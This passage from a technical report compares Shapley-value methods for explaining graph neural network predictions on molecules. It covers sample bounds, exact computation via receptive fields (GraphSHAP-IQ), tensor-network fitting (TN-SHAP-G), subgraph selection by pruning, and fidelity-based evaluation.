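Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded quantities, gives a guarantee. When the payoff is a probability, every marginal contribution lies between −1 and 1. The chance that an average of $T$ independent samples misses the true value by more than $\varepsilon$ is then at most

$$2\,e^{-T\varepsilon^2/2}$$

For an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence, this requires

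$$T = \frac{2 \ln 40}{0.05^2} \approx 2{,}950$$

samples, or 5,900 calls per candidate. The number of nodes doesn't appear in the formula, so sampling remains possible on graphs where enumeration is hopeless. With SubgraphX's 100 samples, the guaranteed error is only 0.27, which is useless for ranking candidates.

In practice the errors are usually much smaller, because the bound allows for contributions that jump between −1 and 1. If the contributions have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, reducing the error to 0.05 takes roughly $(1.96\,\sigma/0.05)^2$ samples. That is about 310 for the pair $\{a,b\}$ in the running example, where $\sigma$ is 0.45, and only 16 if $\sigma$ is 0.1. So it makes sense to track the standard deviation while sampling and stop once the standard error is small enough, instead of fixing the number of samples in advance.

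The number of samples needed per candidate grows slowly with the number of candidates. Under the guarantee, keeping the estimates for 300 candidates all within 0.05 at once takes about 7,500 samples per candidate, two and a half times as many as for a single candidate. Greater precision adds more, since halving the error takes four times as many samples.

Small Shapley values need many samples if the error has to be small relative to the value. Heidari and Rabusseau show that the required number of samples grows with the variance of the contributions divided by the square of the Shapley value. For example, an atom with a value of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.1 needs about 10,000 samples to bring the standard error down to a tenth of the value. Their formula also includes random noise in the model's outputs, and they use it to argue that sampling breaks down when payoffs hardly vary.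 But a trained GNN normally returns the same output for the same masked graph, so this noise term is zero and the argument is much weaker. Choosing a subgraph also rarely requires telling an atom worth 0.010 from one worth 0.012.

### What the explainers use in practice

Bui and colleagues counted calls and measured running times for four game-based explainers. The table shows averages per graph for some of their datasets (MNIST75SP consists of images of handwritten digits, converted into graphs of image regions):

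| Dataset (average nodes) | SubgraphX | SAME | GStarX | MAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphSST2 (10) | 255K | 24K | 17K | 2K |
| BA-2Motifs (25) | 333K, 66.6 s | 45K, 11.6 s | 26K, 19.6 s | 7K, 5.2 s |
| Mutagenic (30) | 258K, 63.6 s | 27K, 6.1 s | 28K, 16.4 s | 3K, 4.9 s |
| MNIST75SP (71) | 2,865K, 823.6 s | 881K, 142.1 s | 72K, 35.8 s | 128K, 44.3 s |

SubgraphX and SAME call the model on new samples for every candidate they score, whereas MAGE calls it only to compute its matrix, which it does once. At 200 calls per score, SubgraphX's total for a short GraphSST2 sentence corresponds to nearly 1,300 scored candidates. GStarX makes roughly a thousand calls per node, and on the largest graphs it needs fewer calls than MAGE.

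Myerson's rule also reduces the number of model calls, because the model has to process only connected subgraphs and the same ones recur in many coalitions. On BA-2Motifs, MAGE needed 51K calls with the Shapley–Taylor index and 7K with the Myerson–Taylor index. At order 3, the counts were 343K and 25K.

On GraphSST2, all four methods used more model calls on average than an exact calculation needs for a sentence of average length, which has ten words and thus 1,024 coalitions. SubgraphX's 255K calls would almost be enough to enumerate every coalition in an 18-node graph. The averages include longer sentences, and a 25-word sentence already has 33 million coalitions, but sampling is unnecessary for short sentences and small molecules. Even a method that samples could store the output for each masked graph, and would then never need more than 1,024 calls on a ten-word sentence.

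Model calls account for only part of the running time. On the Mutagenic dataset, SubgraphX made 86 times as many calls as MAGE but took only 13 times as long, presumably because MAGE also has to find connected components and solve an optimisation problem. GStarX, which has to multiply large matrices to compute its scores, took almost three times as long as SAME on the same dataset, with about the same number of calls.

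Zhang and colleagues timed a different set of methods on 50 molecules from BBBP, using one GPU:

| Method | Time per molecule | Training beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| PGExplainer | 0.03 s | 720 s |
| OrphicX | 0.15 s | 915 s |
| GraphSVX | 3.06 s | – |
| GNNExplainer | 11.92 s | – |
| GStarX | 31.24 s | – |
| SubgraphX | 75.96 s | – |

OrphicX trains a generative model to produce explanations. The time for SubgraphX is close to the 77.8 seconds reported in its own paper. PGExplainer and OrphicX are the obvious choices if only speed matters and there are thousands of molecules to explain, but they don't compute Shapley values. GraphSVX estimates them and was ten times faster than GStarX. A later comparison with exact values examined how accurate its estimates are.

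### Exact values from receptive fields

All the methods so far treat the GNN as a black box. GraphSHAP-IQ, by Muschalik and colleagues, uses the GNN's architecture to compute exact Shapley values with far fewer than $2^n$ calls. It relies on the earlier theorem that, if the pooling and the output layer are both linear, a set of nodes has a dividend of zero unless it fits inside a single receptive field.

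The first of the proof's two steps considers a single node $i$ with receptive field $F_i$. Let $v_i(T)$ be the node's final representation when only the nodes in $T$ are present. Masking nodes outside $F_i$ doesn't change this representation. Suppose a set $S$ has a member $j$ outside $F_i$. The dividend of $S$ in the game $v_i$ is a sum of $v_i(R)$ over the subsets $R$ of $S$, with alternating signs. Each subset $R$ that lacks $j$ can be paired with $R \cup \{j\}$. Both give the same representation but have opposite signs in the sum, so every pair cancels and the dividend is zero.

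The second step moves from nodes to the whole graph. With a linear readout, the model's output is a constant plus a weighted sum of the node representations:

$$v(T) = c + \sum_i w \cdot v_i(T)$$

The dividend of a sum of games is the sum of their dividends, and the constant affects only the empty set's dividend. If $S$ isn't contained in any $F_i$, every term in the sum is zero, so the dividend of $S$ for the whole graph is zero too.

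The algorithm follows directly:

1. List every set of nodes that fits inside at least one receptive field.
2. Run the GNN once for each listed set, with all other nodes masked.
3. Compute the dividend of each listed set from these outputs.
4. Convert the dividends into Shapley values or any interaction index.

Step 3 needs no further calls, because a subset of a set that fits inside a receptive field also fits inside it, and is therefore already on the list. The number of calls is the length of the list, which is at most

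$$\sum_{i} 2^{|F_i|} \;\le\; n \cdot 2^{|F_{\max}|}$$

where $F_{\max}$ is the largest receptive field. The cost is exponential in the size of a receptive field but only linear in the number of nodes. If no node has more than $d$ neighbours, a receptive field has at most $1 + d + d^2 + \dots + d^L$ nodes after $L$ layers, however large the graph is.

For example, when a GNN with one layer runs on a path of ten nodes, each receptive field consists of a node and its one or two neighbours. Of the 1,024 coalitions, 36 fit inside a receptive field: the empty set, 10 single nodes, 9 pairs of neighbours, 8 pairs with one node between them, and 8 triples. These 36 are enough to compute ordinary Shapley values, but only if the readout is linear. The 55 non-empty connected coalitions are enough to compute Myerson values for any model. The 8 pairs with a node between them are disconnected, so a set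 can fit inside a receptive field without being connected.

With 100 nodes in the path, the list grows to just 396 sets. Adding layers is much more expensive than adding nodes. For the path of ten nodes:

| Layers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | 36 | 112 | 320 | 768 | 1,024 |

With five layers, a node in the middle receives information from the whole path, and there is nothing left to save.

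The theorem requires that changes outside a node's receptive field do not affect its representation. Overwriting features, as Muschalik and colleagues do, always satisfies this condition, but deleting nodes may not. In a graph convolutional network, the weight of a message depends on how many neighbours the sender has. A sender at the edge of the receptive field has neighbours outside it, and deleting one of them changes the weight. Deleting nodes also makes a mean readout nonlinear, because the number of nodes it divides by changes between coalitions.

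### How far interactions reach

SubgraphX's $L$-hop cut is approximate even with a linear readout, because two nodes on opposite sides of a receptive field can be up to $2L$ hops apart and still share a dividend.

The smallest example is a path 1–2–3 and a GNN with one layer. Nodes 1 and 3 have a feature of 1, node 2 has a feature of 0, and absent nodes have their features set to 0. Each node adds its neighbours' features to its own, subtracts 1, and replaces a negative result with 0. The readout sums the results. Node 2 ends with a value of 1 only if nodes 1 and 3 are both present, and all other final values are 0. The payoff of 1 therefore requires both nodes, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5. But node 3 is two hops from node 1, outside its one-hop region. Node 1 scores 0 if node 3 is set to zero, as in the SubgraphX paper, and 1 if node 3 is kept, as in the released code.

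A cut at $2L$ hops would be exact for a linear readout, because any set with a nonzero dividend that touches the candidate lies entirely within that distance. Whether one masks or keeps the nodes further away would make no difference to what the candidate adds. This is not much help for molecules, because with three layers the region would extend six bonds in every direction and cover most of a 25-atom molecule. SubgraphX also uses probabilities as payoffs, which adds a nonlinear step, so no cut would be exact.

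A prediction about a single node depends only on the target's receptive field, so one can ignore all nodes more than $L$ hops from the target without error. Muschalik and colleagues point out that methods such as SAME applied a similar restriction to predictions about whole graphs, where it is no longer accurate.

The theorem also implies a limit on what a GNN can detect. Opposite carbons in a benzene ring are three bonds apart, so a receptive field can cover the whole ring only if the network has at least three layers. A two-layer network with a linear readout can't have a dividend that requires all six carbons, so it has to recognise benzene from smaller fragments. The six-carbon dividend described earlier came from a three-layer network.

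### GraphSHAP-IQ on real molecules

For the 30-atom mutagenic molecule in which the interactions along the NO2 bonds mattered most, GraphSHAP-IQ needed 7,693 model calls instead of about $10^9$. That is about 256 calls per atom, the number expected if each atom had its own receptive field of eight atoms.

Muschalik and colleagues calculated the number of calls for every graph in eight datasets. Some of the typical speed-ups over enumeration are:

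| Dataset | Average nodes | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benzene | 20.6 | $10^4$ | $10^3$ | $10^2$ |
| Mutagenicity | 30.3 | $10^5$ | $10^4$ | $10^2$ |
| PROTEINS | 39.1 | $10^5$ | $10^3$ | $10^2$ |
| COX2 | 41.2 | $10^9$ | $10^8$ | $10^6$ |

PROTEINS and COX2 have graphs of similar size, but the speed-up on COX2 is at least 10,000 times larger. COX2's graphs are much sparser, so their receptive fields are smaller. Many graphs with more than 100 nodes needed fewer than $10^5$ model calls when the network had one or two layers.

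A third layer often improves accuracy too little to justify the smaller speed-up when explaining the model. On Mutagenicity, the graph convolutional network's accuracy was 80.7% with two layers and 80.3% with three, while the speed-up fell by a factor of 100. On the Benzene dataset, the third layer raised accuracy from 88.6% to 90.4%, which fits the point about six-carbon rings.

Heidari and Rabusseau measured GraphSHAP-IQ's running time on individual Mutagenicity graphs:

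| Nodes | Largest receptive field | Calls | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 4,096 | 3.6 s |
| 16 | 10 | 2,607 | 1.7 s |
| 36 | 13 | 17,037 | 12.7 s |
| 41 | 16 | 86,319 | 171.1 s |
| 47 | 17 | 286,782 | 928.2 s |

The graph of 16 nodes needed less computation than the graph of 12 because its receptive fields were smaller. Time grows faster than the number of calls in the last two rows, where 3.3 times as many calls took 5.4 times as long. The likely reason is step 3 of the algorithm, which in the published pseudocode computes each dividend as a sum over all subsets of its set. This adds up to $3^k$ terms for a receptive field of $k$ nodes, or about 129 million for 17 nodes. Muschalik and colleagues found running time to be nearly proportional to the number of calls, but they tested only graphs that needed fewer than 10,000 calls.

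When the receptive fields are too large, GraphSHAP-IQ can stop at sets of a chosen maximum size. It then assigns the unexplained part of the payoff to the receptive fields as a whole, so that the values still add up to the prediction. In the experiments, this beat general-purpose sampling methods when most of the important dividends were on small sets. The theorem can also improve sampling methods. If two nodes share no receptive field, their interaction score must be zero, so a sampling method can set it to zero instead of estimating it. This reduced the errors of nearly all the methods tested, but only for interactions. Every node is in some receptive field, so the theorem doesn't set any node's Shapley value to zero.

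### If the readout is not linear

With a nonlinear readout, the second step of the proof fails and any set of nodes can have a dividend, so GraphSHAP-IQ can no longer guarantee exact values. In the earlier comparison of two networks on Mutagenicity, though, the scores for single nodes and pairs were similar and pointed to the NO2 group in both. The error may therefore be small when one needs only low-order scores.

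This excludes quite a few models. Many designers put a small nonlinear neural network after the pooling step, and Zhang and colleagues used maximum pooling, which is also nonlinear, in most of the GNNs they explained. Muschalik and colleagues respond that linear readouts are common in benchmarks and that more complicated ones don't reliably perform better. That is a reason to train new models with a linear readout, but it doesn't help explain an existing model with a nonlinear one.

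When no receptive field covers the whole graph, one extra model call can reveal whether a model has dividends outside its receptive fields. All the dividends must add up to the payoff of the full graph, which GraphSHAP-IQ doesn't use in this case. If the dividends it computes add up to a different value, beyond rounding error, the model has dividends outside its receptive fields. If the two values agree, the omitted dividends could still cancel one another, so it is worth repeating the test on a few large coalitions.

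### Fitting a compact model of the game

TN-SHAP-G, by Heidari and Rabusseau, makes no assumption about the readout. It runs the GNN on a sample of coalitions, fits a compact formula that predicts the payoffs of the others, and calculates Shapley values from the formula.

The formula is a tensor network, which is easiest to see on a path. Let $s_i$ be 1 if node $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent. Each node has two small matrices, one for each case, and the predicted payoff is their product along the path:

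$$\hat v(S) = A_1(s_1)\, A_2(s_2) \cdots A_n(s_n)$$

The first factor is a row and the last a column, so the result is a single number. The matrices in between have $\chi$ rows and $\chi$ columns, where the user chooses $\chi$. With $\chi = 2$, for example, the matrices

$$A_i(s_i) = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & s_i w_i \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

produce the sum of the weights $w_i$ of all nodes that are present, which covers every game without interactions. Larger matrices can represent interactions too. For a path of 30 nodes with $\chi = 4$, the formula has 912 adjustable numbers in place of a billion payoffs. On a graph with branches and rings, each node has an array with one index for every bond, and the calculation sums over the indices that neighbours share.

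The shape of the network is based on the assumption that interactions mostly follow the edges. Suppose a single bond connects two halves of a molecule. The payoffs then form a table with a row for each coalition from one half and a column for each coalition from the other. The formula can reproduce this table exactly only if the table's rank (the number of linearly independent rows) is at most $\chi$. If the two halves interact in complicated ways, $\chi$ has to be large, and the formula loses its advantage.

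To get Shapley values from the formula, imagine that each node arrives at a random time between 0 and 1, which is the same as a random joining order. If node $i$ arrives at time $t$, every other node is already there with probability $t$, independently of the rest. So the Shapley value is

$$\phi_i = \int_0^1 g_i(t)\, dt$$

where $g_i(t)$ is the expected marginal contribution of $i$ when each other node is present with probability $t$. In the running example, part $a$ adds 0.9 if $b$ is present and $c$ is absent, so $g_a(t) = 0.9\,t(1-t)$, and the integral is 0.9/6 = 0.15, as before. In general $g_i$ is a polynomial of degree at most $n-1$, so its values at $n$ points determine the integral exactly. A tensor network can compute such an expected value directly by using the weighted average of the two matrices at each node. No further model calls are necessary, for single nodes or for interactions.

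All the error therefore comes from the fit. If every predicted payoff is within $\varepsilon$ of the true one, every Shapley value is within $2\varepsilon$, and every pair's interaction index is within $4\varepsilon$. A large graph has too many payoffs to check them all, but one can test the formula on coalitions it wasn't fitted to. Heidari and Rabusseau found that a good fit on these coalitions was associated with accurate Shapley values.

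They also prove that the number of calls needed for a good fit grows almost linearly with the number of nodes, provided that $\chi$ and the number of neighbours stay fixed. This result has little bearing on actual molecules because the constant is enormous. A carbon with four bonds and $\chi = 8$ has 8,192 adjustable numbers by itself, yet experiments show that the method works with a few hundred calls for the whole molecule, which the theorem doesn't explain.

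### How accurate it is

On graphs with at most 20 nodes, Heidari and Rabusseau could compare TN-SHAP-G's results with exact values. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists of scores are proportional and about 0 if they are unrelated. On Mutagenicity, the similarity was 0.993 for node Shapley values and 0.969 for pairwise interactions. On a second dataset, it was 0.998 and 0.961.

GraphSVX reached only 0.45 on Mutagenicity and 0.30 on the second dataset. The standard deviations were 0.66 and 0.51, so the scores for some graphs must have been close to useless. The paper attributes this to poor convergence. GraphSVX fits a weighted linear regression to sampled payoffs, which approaches the Shapley values as the number of samples grows, but evidently there were too few. A mismatch between games could also have contributed, because GraphSVX normally cuts the edges of absent nodes,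 whereas the exact values came from a game that only overwrites features. Either way, the inaccuracy makes its time of three seconds per molecule in the timing table much less attractive.

Sampling in general does better than that result suggests. To reach a similarity of 0.95 for single nodes, TN-SHAP-G needed about 50 calls, random joining orders needed about 500, and SHAP-IQ, a sampling method designed for interactions, needed about 5,000. Five hundred calls is not many, so random orders are a reasonable choice for node scores alone, and they are much simpler to implement.

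TN-SHAP-G's accuracy depends on the game and on the type of model. On 15 small molecules, deleting absent nodes instead of overwriting their features lowered the similarity for pairs from 0.991 to 0.886, but for single nodes only from 0.9999 to 0.989. For a graph transformer, a network in which every node can exchange information with every other, the similarity for single nodes was 0.915 on six molecules. One would expect the assumption of local interactions to fail for this kind of model, so 0.915 is a better result than it might seem.

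For graphs of 100 to 620 nodes from PROTEINS, the method first groups the nodes into 12 to 18 regions and fits a smaller network to those regions. On the ten graphs tested, the fitted network explained more than 80% of the variance in the payoffs of new coalitions. Computing exact values is infeasible for graphs this large, so the accuracy of the node scores is unknown.

### One explanation or many

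Fitting the tensor network takes time, but after that each set of scores is cheap. Heidari and Rabusseau therefore compared the total time of TN-SHAP-G and GraphSHAP-IQ for repeated queries about the same graph, using 20 Mutagenicity graphs with at most 20 nodes. They did this under two training regimes, whose times should not be mixed. In the slower one, the average totals were:

| Queries per graph | TN-SHAP-G | GraphSHAP-IQ | Graphs where TN-SHAP-G was faster |
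|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 197.8 s | 11.6 s | 0 of 20 |
| 5 | 206.2 s | 57.9 s | 1 of 20 |
| 20 | 237.8 s | 231.6 s | 6 of 20 |
| 50 | 301.1 s | 579.1 s | 17 of 20 |
| 100 | 406.7 s | 1,158.1 s | 18 of 20 |

In the other regime, with a smaller training budget and a GPU, fitting took 4.12 seconds on average. A query then took 0.010 seconds for the nodes and 0.119 seconds for the pairs, while GraphSHAP-IQ took 2.08 seconds to compute both. The paper gives a break-even point of about five queries, although the average times alone imply three.

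In both regimes, the comparison assumes that GraphSHAP-IQ starts from scratch for every query, which is unnecessary. Its first run produces all the dividends, and the user can store them and calculate any Shapley value or interaction index from them without calling the model again. Further queries then take almost no computation with GraphSHAP-IQ either. On these small graphs, that makes it the better choice even for 100 queries, because it is faster on the first query and its values are exact (given a linear readout).

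There is a stronger reason to use TN-SHAP-G on graphs with large receptive fields. In one test, GraphSHAP-IQ ran out of memory on all four of the large PROTEINS graphs, while TN-SHAP-G handled all four. According to the same paper, GraphSHAP-IQ could process fewer than 30% of the graphs in PROTEINS. TN-SHAP-G is also an option for models with a nonlinear readout or an architecture the user doesn't know.

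### A quantum proposal

*QGShap* (2025) proposes using a quantum computer to speed up the exact calculation. Amplitude amplification, the technique behind quantum search, in principle reduces the number of evaluations to about its square root, which for a 30-atom molecule would be $2^{15}$, or about 33,000. Each evaluation would have to run the whole GNN as a quantum circuit, which is far more demanding than an ordinary model call. The experiments used synthetic graphs small enough for exact values, so they can show that the method gives the right scores but not that it saves time. GraphSHAP-IQ already needs only 7,693 ordinary calls for a 30-atom molecule when the readout is linear.

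### Matching the method to the graph

The best method depends mainly on the size of the graph and of its receptive fields. The limits in this table are rough. At 18 nodes, enumeration takes about as much computation as one run of SubgraphX. GraphSHAP-IQ began to take minutes per graph when receptive fields reached 16 nodes.

| Graph size | Depth | Readout | Scores needed | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
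| Up to about 18 nodes | Any | Any | Any number | Enumerate all coalitions and store the outputs |
| Larger | Receptive fields of up to about 16 nodes (often one or two layers) | Linear, with logits as payoff | Any number | GraphSHAP-IQ, storing the dividends |
| Any | Target's receptive field has up to about 18 nodes | None (prediction for one node) | Any number | Enumerate coalitions within the target's receptive field |
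| Larger | Any | Nonlinear or unknown | Single nodes, or a few subgraphs | Random joining orders, until the standard error is small enough |
| Larger | Receptive fields too large for GraphSHAP-IQ | Linear | Single nodes, or a few subgraphs | Random joining orders |
| Larger | Any for which GraphSHAP-IQ is unsuitable | Any | Many nodes and interactions | TN-SHAP-G, tested on new coalitions |
| Larger | Any | Any | Hundreds of candidate subgraphs | Removal and isolation scores or MAGE's matrix first, then random orders for the finalists |

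## Selecting an explanation and checking it

Users want an explainer to give each part the credit it deserves for the prediction, and to select the small set of parts that best preserves the prediction. The Shapley axioms are about credit, but many explainers use Shapley values for selection by keeping the parts with the highest scores.

### When the top scores belong to duplicates

Suppose a molecule has a part $c$, a duplicate $c'$ and a third part $d$. The payoff is 0.6 if $c$ or $c'$ is present (or both), plus 0.25 if $d$ is present. Whichever duplicate joins first adds 0.6 and the other adds nothing, so each has a Shapley value of 0.30. Part $d$ always adds 0.25. If the explanation has room for two parts, the ranking picks the two duplicates:

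| Explanation | Sum of Shapley values | Merged-player value | Payoff alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| $c$ and $c'$ | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| $c$ and $d$ | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.85 |

The second explanation preserves the whole prediction and the first loses 0.25 of it. Merged into one player, $c$ and $d$ add 0.85 if they join before $c'$ and 0.25 if they join after it, for an average of 0.55, so a search like SubgraphX's would also choose the duplicates. MAGE's matrix accounts for the overlap with a pair score of −0.6 for $c$ and $c'$, and the plain sums of its entries are 0.60 for the duplicates and 0.85 for $c$ and $d$. But with $\tau = 1$, the setting in its main experiments, the negative entry no longer counts and the duplicates score higher, at 1.2 to 0.85.

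*Shapley values for feature selection* (Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen, 2021) uses small counterexamples like this to argue that the axioms can work against the goals of selection. Here the problem is symmetry, which requires the duplicates to get equal credit. Each gets half of 0.6, which is still more than 0.25, although the second copy is useless in a short explanation. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) adds that selection has to avoid redundancy, since otherwise one could report all the features.

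*Explaining by Removing* points out that the Shapley axioms don't apply directly to selection methods, which return a set instead of dividing up a payoff. The closest equivalent of symmetry is that swapping a player in an optimal set for an identical one outside it gives another optimal set. So if $c$ and $c'$ are identical, $\{c,d\}$ and $\{c',d\}$ are equally good, and neither has to include both copies. Such properties don't single out one selection method, so selection has no counterpart to Shapley's uniqueness theorem.

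The duplicates $c$ and $c'$ are the right answer for a chemist who wants to make the molecule harmless, because deleting both lowers the payoff by 0.60, whereas deleting $c$ and $d$ lowers it by only 0.25. "The most important subgraph" could mean the set that best preserves the prediction or the set whose deletion lowers the payoff most, and these sets differ when there are duplicates.

### Selecting by pruning

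Papillon and Miolane cite the problem with duplicates, and TopoSHAP handles credit and selection separately. It computes Shapley values for credit. For selection, it starts with all the players and repeatedly removes the one whose loss lowers the payoff least. With 25 atoms, the first round takes 25 model calls, the next 24, and so on, for a total of at most 325 including the call on the full graph. A single pass produces a candidate explanation of every size.

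In the duplicate example, removing either copy does not lower the payoff at first, so the method drops one of them. Removing the other copy would then lower the payoff by 0.6, so the method keeps it. The resulting two-part explanation, one copy and $d$, has the full payoff of 0.85.

But pruning can fail too. In the running example, the payoff is 0.9 if $c$ is present or $a$ and $b$ are both present. Removing any single part costs nothing, so all three are tied in the first round:

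| Removed first | Two parts left | Their payoff | One part left | Its payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | $b$, $c$ | 0.9 | $c$ | 0.9 |
| $b$ | $a$, $c$ | 0.9 | $c$ | 0.9 |
| $c$ | $a$, $b$ | 0.9 | $a$ or $b$ | 0 |

TopoSHAP breaks ties by removing the player with the lower index. If the file lists $c$ first, the one-part explanation has a value of 0, even though $c$ alone would preserve the whole prediction. Papillon and Miolane state that the method is not guaranteed to find the best set.

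Breaking ties by Shapley value would fix this case, since $c$ has 0.60 and the others have 0.15. It wouldn't help if removing $c$ caused a drop 0.001 smaller than removing any other part, because there would be no tie. A more robust fix is to run a second search that starts from nothing and adds the most valuable part each time, then keep the better result at each size. The second search finds $c$ immediately, but it can miss two parts that are valuable only together, which pruning handles well. For 25 atoms, both searches together take at most 650 calls.

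Checking every candidate is feasible when explanations are small. Each graph in BA-2Motifs has 25 nodes and a five-node motif. Such a graph has 68,405 sets of one to five nodes, and checking them all takes about a minute at one call per set and a millisecond per call. SubgraphX used about 333,000 calls on each of these graphs, so finding the set with the highest payoff takes about a fifth as many calls as SubgraphX's approximate search for the highest Shapley value.

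### TopoSHAP on molecules with known answers

Papillon and Miolane tested both outputs on four datasets from GraphXAI, a benchmark in which a known functional group determines each molecule's label. The score is the number of atoms that the explanation and the annotated group share, divided by the number that belong to either. All the explainers were told the size of the group. For each method, the table shows the better of its results on two types of GNN, averaged over three training runs:

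| | Benzene | Fluoride-carbonyl | Mutagenicity | Alkane-carbonyl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopoSHAP, highest Shapley values | 0.859 | 0.507 | 0.798 | 0.500 |
| TopoSHAP, pruning | 0.969 | 0.340 | 0.480 | 0.354 |
| SubgraphX | 0.796 | 0.439 | 0.344 | 0.296 |
| PGExplainer | 0.642 | 0.555 | 0.290 | 0.205 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.443 | 0.210 | 0.158 | 0.162 |
| Random | 0.250 | 0.219 | 0.132 | 0.173 |

Pruning did better on Benzene, but the plain Shapley ranking did better on the other three datasets. When the two GNN types are counted separately, the ranking did better in seven of eight comparisons. This is the opposite of what we would expect from the duplicate example.

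The likely reason is that pruning searches for a high payoff, while the benchmark measures agreement with the group that chemists annotated. In a related experiment with topological networks, the pruned set had a higher payoff than the annotated group in 74% to 100% of the molecules, depending on the dataset and the features. Some of the pruned sets may be artefacts, because a search for the highest payoff among hundreds of odd fragments tends to find those on which the model's output is erratically high. Shapley values are less sensitive to such outputs.

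Pruning took 0.33 to 0.67 seconds per molecule, compared with 3.3 to 4.0 seconds for the Shapley values and 21 to 52 seconds for SubgraphX, even though SubgraphX ran for only 10 iterations instead of its usual 20.

### Fidelity as a yardstick

Most datasets have no annotated answers, so researchers usually test explanations with Fidelity (the removal score) and Inverse Fidelity (which carries the same information as the isolation score). The faults of these two scores matter just as much in testing as in selecting an explanation. In the duplicate example, $\{c,c'\}$ has the better Fidelity, 0.60 against 0.25, and $\{c,d\}$ has the better Inverse Fidelity, 0 against 0.25 (lower is better). Reporting only one of the two scores therefore decides, in effect, which explanation ranks higher.

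A test can also follow the whole ranking instead of one subgraph. Papillon and Miolane delete the players one by one, from the highest score to the lowest, and measure the area under the curve of the predicted probability. A good ranking makes the probability collapse early, so lower is better. They compared Shapley values with the removal scores of single players, using the same model and the same masking:

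| | NCI1 | NCI109 | MUTAG | PROTEINS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0.218 | 0.203 | 0.175 | 0.338 |
| Removal scores | 0.254 | 0.240 | 0.231 | 0.431 |
| Random order | 0.545 | 0.491 | 0.481 | 0.666 |

NCI1 and NCI109 are further molecular datasets. The SubgraphX experiments lacked this kind of comparison, although this one ranks single players instead of subgraphs. Shapley values did best on all four datasets, even though the test might be expected to favor removal scores. However, removal scores achieved between 72% and 89% of the Shapley values' improvement over a random order, with one model call per player.

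Fidelity can also mislead if one looks only at the size of the change. Akkas and Azad (2025), in *Shapley-Value-Based Graph Sparsification for GNN Inference*, object that an edge can seem important because it makes the prediction worse. They used signed Shapley values to choose which edges to delete from whole citation networks, and on Cora they deleted 80% of the edges while losing less than two percentage points of accuracy. This report's Fidelity formula is signed, so the objection applies mainly to versions that take absolute values and to explainers that give only non-negative scores.

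The result also depends on how the evaluator removes parts of the graph. *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni, 2026) compares deleting an edge from the graph with keeping the edge but setting its message to zero. If a node averages the messages from three neighbours, each message has a weight of 1/3. Deleting two of the edges raises the weight of the third message to 1, while setting their messages to zero leaves it at 1/3. A graph isomorphism network adds up the messages without such weights, so the two methods are equivalent there.

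Di Mauro and colleagues used a gradient-based explainer to rank the edges once with each kind of removal, then tested both rankings under both kinds. In nine of 11 combinations of dataset and model, each ranking scored higher under the kind of removal it was built with. They didn't test Shapley-based explainers, but the same bias could easily affect a comparison between SubgraphX, which sets features to zero, and GStarX, which deletes nodes.

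### A correction for unfamiliar graphs

Zheng and colleagues illustrate the out-of-distribution problem with MUTAG, where the annotated explanation has only two edges and is therefore far smaller than any training molecule. Their corrected scores, Fid-alpha, keep the masked graphs closer to the original by removing only a random part of what the usual scores remove:

$$\text{Fid}_{\alpha_1,+} = \mathbb{E}\left[ f_y(\mathcal{G}) - f_y\big(\mathcal{G} \setminus E_{\alpha_1}(g)\big) \right]$$

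$$\text{Fid}_{\alpha_2,-} = \mathbb{E}\left[ f_y(\mathcal{G}) - f_y\big(g \cup E_{\alpha_2}(\mathcal{G} \setminus g)\big) \right]$$

Here $E_\alpha$ picks each edge independently with probability $\alpha$. The first score removes a fraction $\alpha_1$ of the explanation's edges, and the second keeps the whole explanation and a fraction $\alpha_2$ of the other edges. With $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0$, the scores are the ordinary Fidelity and Inverse Fidelity. Zheng and colleagues used $\alpha_1 = 0.1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0.9$, and averaged over 50 random draws.

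To test the scores, they took motifs that are known to determine the labels and damaged them to varying degrees, by dropping some of their edges and adding edges from elsewhere in the graph. A good score should get steadily worse as the damage increases. For Fidelity, this means a rank correlation of −1 with the amount of damage:

| | Fidelity, GCN | Fid-alpha, GCN | Fidelity, GIN | Fid-alpha, GIN |
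|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motifs | −0.92 | −1.00 | −0.84 | −1.00 |
| MUTAG | −0.19 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Tree-Cycles | 0.23 | −0.99 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| Tree-Grid | 0.10 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The last two datasets involve predictions about single nodes in trees with cycles or grids attached. Ordinary Fidelity often failed to track the damage, while Fid-alpha tracked it almost perfectly in seven of eight cases. In the eighth, a GIN on Tree-Grid, both scores improved as the explanation got worse. Zheng and colleagues suspect that this model generalises poorly. Another possibility is that the model doesn't rely on the grids, in which case a faithful score should not match the annotation. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities because it assumes that the model uses the motif.

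Fid-alpha does nothing about size, so it still has to be read alongside Sparsity.

Because Fid-alpha stays close to the full graph, it also gives almost no credit to parts that can substitute for each other. Suppose either of two parts is enough for a payoff of 0.9, and the explanation contains both. Its ordinary Fidelity is 0.9. If each part is removed with probability 0.1, both disappear in one draw out of a hundred, so Fid-alpha is 0.009. In the duplicate example, Fid-alpha reverses the order of the two explanations, with 0.006 for $\{c,c'\}$ and 0.025 for $\{c,d\}$. (These figures treat each part as a single removable unit.) Reporting Fid-alpha alongside ordinary Fidelity therefore makes sense, but a large gap between them could come from redundancy as well as from unfamiliar inputs.

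Another approach, used in *F-Fidelity* (2024), is to fine-tune the model to handle masked graphs better, but the score then partly describes the fine-tuned model rather than the original. Many evaluations still use neither approach. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (2026) finds that tests of GNN explanations often neglect the out-of-distribution problem. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) warns that a low Fidelity may reflect the model's weakness on masked graphs rather than a poor explanation, and relies mainly on human annotations instead.

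### Two benchmarks that disagree

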